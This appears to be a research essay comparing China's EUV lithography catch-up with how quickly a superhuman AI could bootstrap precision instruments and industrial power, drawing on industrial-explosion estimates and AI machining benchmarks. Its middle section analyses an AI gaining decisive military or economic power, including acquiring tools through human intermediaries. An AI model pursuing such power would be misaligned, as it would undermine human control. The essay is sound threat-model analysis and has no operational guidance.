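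A month later another company, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million, or about 3% of the price of one ASML machine), mainly from a Singapore fund. The Russian-language article *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports EUVIC's claim to have built China's first engineering prototype of this kind of source, which Langdao Silex might dispute. Unlike ASML, EUVIC plans to use solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide lasers, a collecting mirror made of many small pieces instead of a single large one, and wider nozzles that should clog less often. Its chief executive says the prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing photoresist, which need much less light than printing does.

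Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that a South Korean company had also built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this meant little for commercial chip production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He recalled a Chinese claim from a few years ago to have built a 193 nanometre machine, but said he had never heard of anyone using it in mass production. The experts Jo consulted doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

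### Elapsed times

| Stage | ASML and earlier EUV researchers | China |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work to a prototype that makes EUV light | Mid-1980s to 2001, about 16 years | 2019 to early 2025, about 6 years |
| Prototype to chips | 2001 to 2018–19, about 18 years, to chips on sale | 3 years to working chips if it meets the 2028 target, 5 if 2030 is right |
| Source of 10–15 watts to a 250-watt source in production | About 2011 to 2018–19, 7 or 8 years | 15 watts in 2026; the company expects to sell a source in 3 to 5 years, at a power it has not given |
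| Founding of the company to immersion machines in production | 1984 to about 2006, some 22 years | 2002 (SMEE) to 2026, 24 years, with factory tests still under way |

Counting from 2019, when its recruitment drive began, China took six years to assemble a prototype, a little over a third of the time the original took. But the Chinese institute that made the optics cannot have started from nothing that year, and China had help from the people and parts of ASML, the company that invented the machine. Making all of it in China would have taken longer.

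The second row compares China's plan with ASML's history, but the two timelines end at different points. The plan ends with a working chip, which would show that every part of the machine has functioned at least once. ASML's eighteen years ended with chips that customers could buy, and to get there it had to increase the power of its light source about twenty-fivefold after 2011. If Chinese engineers make a working chip in 2030, they may still have most of that work to do.

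The latecomer has saved no time with immersion machines, even though SMEE's engineers could read about working machines for most of those 24 years and could inspect ASML's in Chinese factories. Part of the explanation must be that until recently Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML and had little reason to wait for SMEE. The date for ASML is approximate because it comes from the statement in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* that the company has dominated the market for two decades.

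### Other influences on the pace

Export controls cut Chinese engineers off from Zeiss's mirrors, and Potkin's sources say the controls have slowed the work for years. But the controls are also why the government pays for the work and why chipmakers will accept an inferior machine. A latecomer with the same knowledge and free access to suppliers would go faster, but it might not try to build its own machine.

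ASML nearly ran out of money, while the Chinese effort has state backing and employs thousands of engineers, so some of the time saved between 2019 and 2025 must be due to spending rather than knowledge. But secrecy probably caused delays. Recruits in Shenzhen worked under false names, and Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, keeps its teams from knowing what the others do. The physicists Collins studied lost months because they didn't talk to laboratories with the same problem, and isolated teams are likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

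The evidence is also thin. Most of the Shenzhen story comes from two anonymous people, and some details come from only one. Later articles such as Business Standard's *How China's 'Manhattan Project' aims to break Western control of AI chips* repeat the Reuters report without confirming it. The claims about light sources come from companies seeking investors. Jo's experts suggest that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade foreign governments that the controls are pointless, and partly because state projects have to show results. Exaggeration is therefore likely, although a secret programme may also have achieved things that nobody has reported.

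### Design, components, yield and volume

Knowledge shortens the design stage most. Chinese engineers could know from the start to put water under the lens, hit each tin droplet twice and avoid 157 nanometre light. They also know the machine can work, which matters when early results are bad. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without knowing it could work. Nikon and EUVIC both changed the leader's design, so a latecomer can sometimes improve on it too.

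Nikon could make its own lenses. The Shenzhen engineers know what an EUV mirror has to do, but they lack the polishing and measuring machines that Zeiss built up over decades, and they can't get those by hiring people. The gap extends to materials. James reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use. Langdao Silex's figure of 90% domestic parts is hard to interpret because the company hasn't said whether it counts parts or their value. As with RepRap, the remaining 10% could be the hardest to make.

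Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and small faults reduce it quickly. If a chip has 40 layers and the machine ruins 1% of the chips on each layer, only 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, survive. At 0.1% per layer, 96% survive. An engineer who knows this still has to find each fault by running wafers, which can take months. JP Morgan analysts quoted in The Straits Times said that Aishengna, too, has to prove its yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. SMEE claims a record of that kind for its dry machines, while Aishengna has only begun to collect one.

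A company with a good machine can still have trouble making enough of them. In 1981 GCA had far more orders than it could fill because Zeiss could not deliver lenses fast enough, and *The Fab visualizations* attributes much of Nikon's early gain to those missed deliveries. If Aishengna builds twenty immersion machines in 2027, it will make about an eighth as many as ASML plans to make that year.

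## Whether a superhuman AI would have to repeat the steps

Chinese engineers know how an EUV machine works but cannot yet make its mirrors. An AI that reasoned faster and better than any human expert would start in much the same position, with a great deal of knowledge and only the tools that already exist. There is an argument that it would stay there for a long time:

1. Some decisive knowledge or power is out of reach without instruments better than today's.
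2. Making those instruments requires more exact manufacture than anyone can do now.
3. Exactness of that sort comes in steps, and each step needs tools from the one before.
4. Each step takes physical time that thinking cannot remove.
5. Therefore, superhuman intelligence alone gives no quick advantage of this kind.

The argument doesn't cover other ways an AI might gain power, such as writing software, persuading people or running ordinary factories well. It also doesn't establish how long the steps would take. If each took only a week, all four premises could be true and the AI would still have its new instrument within months. The argument therefore needs a reason to think the physical time adds up to years.

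### What existing instruments already allow

Some discoveries had to wait for an instrument. A brilliant physicist in 1920 might have guessed that oxygen had undiscovered isotopes, but he could not have known whether he was right without spectra good enough to show their faint bands.

Existing instruments have recorded far more than people have understood. Biologists spent about fifty years working out the shapes of proteins, mostly with X-rays. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned from those shapes to predict many others. It needed no new instrument, but it could not have learned this without the earlier measurements.

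Military and economic power may depend on new instruments even less than knowledge does. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work but use only present-day technology. If its output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Even Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about building with molecules since 1981, argues in AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies* that advanced nanotechnology matters less than it might seem, because more ordinary advances in robotics and production have broadly similar implications. The first premise is therefore safe for some questions in physics and biology but doubtful for military and economic power.

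### Better instruments from ordinary parts

A new instrument doesn't always need more precise parts. Chipmakers got a shorter wavelength by putting water under a lens, and Harrison's group got a high resolving power from a grating with fewer grooves. An AI that knew all of optics and could check millions of arrangements a day should find more such workarounds than people have.

Surfaces also can't get much more accurate, since EUV mirrors are already accurate to about the width of an atom. If the next instruments need more exact manufacture, it must be of another kind, such as the same accuracy over a larger area or control over where the atoms sit inside a solid. So the second premise is true of some instruments, but probably not of all the important ones.

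### Exactness from chemistry

An AI could skip most of the steps, as any newcomer to the industry can today, by buying existing tools through people or companies willing to act for it. It would still have to develop the tools that nobody sells.

Chemistry offers a more radical way around the third premise. Molecules of the same protein have the same atoms joined in the same order, so nobody has to measure them to make them alike, unlike steel pins, which always differ slightly in size. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that link amino acids one at a time in the order a gene specifies. The accuracy comes from the atoms and their bonds, not from a chain of machine tools.

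Ribosomes do make mistakes. If they insert the wrong amino acid once in 10,000 times, 97% of proteins with 300 amino acids have no errors, and at once in 1,000, 74% have none. But a mistake swaps one amino acid for another rather than making every component slightly too large, so errors don't build up from copy to copy as they do with screws.

Heat is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to build with molecules. Everything at that scale shakes, and the typical distance by which an arm strays from its position is

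√(kT / stiffness)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Drexler wants molecular machines to bring reactive molecules together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, which by this formula needs a stiffness of at least 0.4 newtons per metre. An arm ten times softer would stray by 0.3 nanometres, more than the width of an atom. Proteins are soft, which is presumably one reason why he expects later machines to use other materials.

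Exact small pieces don't automatically make an exact large object either. Suppose a builder joins identical blocks 5 nanometres long, and each joint is uncertain by 0.1 nanometres. A row one metre long has 200 million blocks, so independent errors would add up to

0.1 × √200,000,000 = 1,400 nanometres

or 1.4 µm. A good crystal does much better, because its atoms hold on to neighbours on every side. But even a perfect crystal sags under its own weight and grows when it warms. If molecular machines made a telescope mirror, somebody would still have to test it with an interferometer.

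### What chemists have built

Designing a protein that folds into a chosen shape was very difficult until AI models learned to do it. MNT Weekly Delta (2026), a digest of research news, lists several recent results. One group used AI to design antibodies that attach to chosen targets, and electron microscopy confirmed how they fit. Another designed proteins that assemble themselves into large cages, though the digest lists this work's peer review as unconfirmed. Chemists have also used a molecular motor to direct the synthesis of another molecule.

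Physicists can place single atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope, and in 1989 two of them spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. The method is far too slow for manufacturing. A microgram of carbon contains about 50 million billion atoms, and placing one every second would take 1.6 billion years.

The machines most important to the argument are still proposals. Drexler's next goal is a molecular 3D printer made of self-assembling parts, in which tiny motors would position molecules. Many such printers would work in parallel. In AI Prospects' *MSEP*, about a software project he has helped support and steer, he calls the path to such a printer "clear in outline" but acknowledges that nobody has described the paths beyond it in detail. He expects those paths to lead to factories that build large objects with every atom in its intended place.

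Others are more cautious. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the field as early-stage and its literature as full of older, speculative papers. An earlier survey by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found too little agreement on feasibility to judge whether policy research would be effective. Ribosomes are molecular machines that make proteins, but their existence doesn't prove that similar machines could make a computer or a lathe.

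Even Drexler writes that the chain of steps "remains long" on the molecular route, running from protein engineering through several more generations of materials and devices. That route therefore replaces one sequence of generations with another.

But the new generations could be much shorter. A laboratory can order a gene by post, grow cells that make the protein and test it within weeks. If each round of this took three weeks, twenty rounds would take just over a year. Nobody knows how many rounds a molecular printer would need, or whether they would all be that quick. The laboratory would also rely on DNA synthesisers and electron microscopes, but it could buy these from conventional industry.

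### How much of a generation is thinking

Suppose that design takes 60% of the time of a manufacturing generation, and that making, waiting and testing take the other 40%. If AI reduced the design time to zero, the generation would go

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast

and one that used to last ten years would last four. More generally, if design takes a share d of the time and AI does it s times as fast, then

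speed-up = 1 / (1 − d + d/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If design takes 60% of the time (d = 0.6), making it ten times as fast speeds up the generation 2.2 times, and making it a hundred times as fast speeds it up 2.46 times. Beyond that, faster design makes almost no difference, and the speedup depends mainly on d.

| Design's share of the time | Speed-up with design 10 times as fast | Speed-up with instant design | Length of a ten-year generation with instant design |
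|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7 years |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4 years |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 1 year |

Nobody seems to have measured design's share for a ruling engine or an EUV machine. Drexler thinks design is a costly bottleneck for production machinery in general. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, he argues that efficient factories use chains of simple devices that each make a single motion, rather than humanoid robots, which he considers needlessly expensive, clumsy and slow. If such a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, a factory gets a thousand times the output for the same money. But each new product needs many specialised devices, which Drexler expects AI to design to suit the machine tools and 3D printers that will make their parts.

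This argument is strong for goods that a factory makes by the million. A device that repeats one motion should also repeat its errors, so a controller could correct them. But a laboratory may want only one copy of a new instrument, and a chain of a thousand specialized devices is poorly suited to making a single mirror.

The calculation with 60% has a weakness because it treats the other 40%, the physical time, as fixed. Much of the physical time in the history of instruments went into failed attempts or methods that were slower than necessary, such as Michelson's lapping of his long screw. If AI removed the design time and halved the physical time, the generation would go five times as fast, or ten times as fast if AI cut the physical time to a quarter.

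Some of the physical time would remain however well the AI planned. A thick slab of glass has to cool slowly, and a block of steel has to sit for years before a laboratory can be sure it has stopped drifting. An AI could choose thinner glass or an alloy with a long record of stability, but it would sometimes need a material that nobody has tested. The fourth premise is therefore true as stated. The length of the remaining time is uncertain, and could plausibly range from months to several years for a single generation.

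### People working under AI direction

Much physical work is slow because people do it less well than they could. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could change this before anyone builds good robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. The AI would also plan the work of whole factories.

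In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from desk jobs to manual ones would double it again. They multiply these gains to get a 12-fold increase, which they round to about 10. Its summary suggests that this could happen within a few years.

The estimates for workers and firms come from comparing the best with the average. The best firms probably already have some of the best workers and machines, so multiplying the two factors may count part of the gain twice. Some readers doubted that the number of manual workers could double quickly. Others thought the estimate too low, because the very best workers may be many times better than the average. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note.

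A tenfold rise in total output would not make each instrument ten times as quick to build. AI advice might help a trainee learn scraping sooner, but it would not make a casting settle faster.

### Robots that build robots

After people working under AI direction, Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories that build more robot factories. They estimate the doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturing adds about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment, so it could in principle replace its own value in about two years. Factories that run day and night under better management should do it in a year or less.
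- A robot that works around the clock at twice the average worker's pace does work worth about $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly lengthens this to one or two years, and savings on the wages of engineers and managers bring it back to about a year.

Both methods use the value of goods as a crude measure of what robots could build. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, giving a doubling time of about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

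Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to speed up, because goods usually get cheaper as producers gain experience. They use animals as a guide to the eventual limit. They suggest that very small machines might one day double in number in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks.

Some readers thought these estimates were too slow. They saw no reason to think evolution had found the fastest possible doubling time, and suspected that a superhuman AI might skip large robots and develop nanotechnology in one laboratory. One reader proposed growing vast numbers of fruit-fly-sized creatures and merging them into large biological robots, as a caterpillar's tissues become a butterfly's. Another reader thought the estimates were too fast for solar-powered factories, because today's solar panels take about a year to collect the energy needed to make new ones.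 But duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days, so that limit does not apply to every possible solar-powered machine.

Biology shows that fast copying is possible, but a fly copies a design that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Nobody has yet designed an animal from scratch, let alone one that can build a factory. Anyone who argues that an AI could do so in days is assuming the ability that is in dispute.

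Binder starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and calculates how fast the whole economy could grow if robots did the work and nearly everything was reinvested. He finds that it could double about every year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes few robots and too few machine tools. According to his more detailed *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, output of machinery and metals would double in months, but electricity would take about four years, or 2.4 if factories and power plants ran day and night.

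Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, count factories and components instead, and assume that ordinary people manage the work. They find that a new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints. If each robot needs six planetary reducers and the world makes three million a year, it can make at most 500,000 robots a year. The tolerances are in micrometres, not nanometres, so they expect production to expand quickly.

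| Estimate | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Robots double in about a year, and eventually in days or weeks | AI does all the thinking; technology improves later |
| Binder | Total output doubles in about a year, after a slower start | Robots do all the work; US methods of 2017 |
| Denain and Rivière | From 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 to at least 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030 | Demand jumps at the end of 2027; human managers |

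*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it objected that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The objection seems fair, because Binder assumes AI that can already do all human work and argues only briefly that governments would fail to stop the robots.

All these estimates concern quantity, which is the more important limitation for the argument about instruments. Binder assumes that the economy uses 2017 methods however large it grows, so it never produces a new generation of tools.

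More machines can still save time indirectly. If one ruling engine has a 35% chance of finishing a large grating without a breakdown, six engines working at once have a 92% chance of producing at least one good grating. An industry with many robots could also test hundreds of alloys or mirror coatings side by side. Working in parallel shortens a generation when the delay comes from bad luck or from not knowing which option is best, but not when one step has to finish before the next can start.

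In theoretical work, Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it on its own.

### AI and the supply of chip machines

Fast growth would be hardest to achieve in chipmaking, because chipmakers depend on a few machines with long supply chains. According to a rough estimate from inside the industry, if AI could do all desk work at ten times human speed, growth in production of the most advanced chips would rise from about 14% a year to only 17 or 18% a year over the next two or three years.

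AI engineers could help a chip factory trace defects to their causes, choose better settings and plan construction. But they would still have to spend months running wafers, because a change in one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and no simulation yet captures all these interactions. Humanoid robots would add little, because machines already move the wafers in advanced factories and people mainly do repairs. Above all, a factory cannot expand without lithography machines, and ASML can make only a limited number each year.

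The estimate is largely a guess, and the supply of machines is more flexible than it implies. ASML already plans to increase its output without superhuman AI, and its brighter light source should benefit a chipmaker as much as having 50% more machines. Better yield would also help. If the share of good chips on a wafer rises from 70% to 90%, the factory can sell 29% more chips from the same equipment. AI engineers could plausibly make these improvements happen sooner, although each can happen only once.

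The sceptics and Binder disagree less about the first few years than their conclusions suggest. If electricity output doubles in four years, it grows by an average of 19% a year, close to the 17 or 18% that the sceptical estimate gives for advanced chips. Binder's very fast growth comes later, once the economy has built more of the machines that make machines. His tables record purchases by whole industries, so they cannot show whether buyers are waiting for one firm's mirrors.

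If ASML, with AI doing much of its engineering, went from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, that would count against the sceptical view. Its present plans would bring it to about 110. A different method of printing chips would also count against the view, if factories could adopt it quickly. Even if chip supply grew slowly, AI could become more capable through better algorithms on existing chips.

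### AI in the workshop today

Engineers already use AI for parts of this work, from adjusting chip masks to finding defects in chip factories. At least one machinist reports that AI coding tools can write programs for loading pallets and setting tool positions. *Toward deep automation* (AI Prospects) quotes a Chinese company's claim that AI-assisted engineering helped cut the price of a chess-playing robot from about $40,000 to $1,000. The company stands to gain from the claim, and such a robot doesn't need to be very accurate. Aghaei (2026) reviews uses of language models across manufacturing, from planning to maintenance, and concludes that they could improve decisions.

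Tests of what the models can do without help give mixed results. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) reported that no leading model could produce a physically sound plan for machining one simple part. Karvonen attributed the failures to a lack of data, since machinists rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer, repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Each model received an engineering drawing and had to list every lathe operation in order. A program then ran 30 to 50 checks on the plan. The models usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the tolerance. They all rejected a metal bar that was just too short to hold firmly and cut off cleanly.

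None of them produced a working plan for the harder of the two parts. Their plans sometimes left the free end of the bar unsupported, which would let it bend under the tool, or gave one diameter in place of another. Asking them to review their own work did not raise their scores.

Almost every check has to pass, because one mistake usually ruins the part. If a model gets each of 40 operations right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 45% of its plans will be perfect. At 99.9%, the figure is 96%. A modest improvement on each operation could therefore more than double the share of perfect plans.

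Something similar has happened with a robot dog. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate the robot at all on a set of tasks. People using the model were about twice as effective as people without it, but still needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks on its own in under ten minutes. Given this much progress in nine months, the lathe test may already be out of date.

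Simulation is easier for the models than machining. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Fable 5 for Physical AI, which performs best?*, published by the software company JuliaHub, reports tests of models on five modelling problems using the company's own tools. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.889 out of 1, and each attempt cost $9.60 and took 16 minutes. An engineer might spend days on such work, so the results suggest that design time is falling, although five problems chosen by a vendor are weak evidence.

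Reliability on physical tasks is a greater obstacle. Epoch AI reports that robots already do simpler jobs commercially, such as warehouse picking, but are not yet reliable enough at harder tasks for widespread use. In CUNY's *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026), one manufacturer said he didn't see robots walking around his shop floor, and others expected adoption in smaller firms to be harder than installing a software update.

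Building a new instrument also requires discovering things nobody knows, and current models seem weaker at that than at familiar work. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, a set of building tasks that agents must solve by trying things out. Some of the strongest models available in March 2026 struggled with the hard tasks, which required exploration and creativity. The researchers hypothesize that agents need to learn by interacting with the world, because training data can cover only a tiny part of what might happen there. If they are right, an AI could learn much of what it needs for a new ruling engine only by running one.
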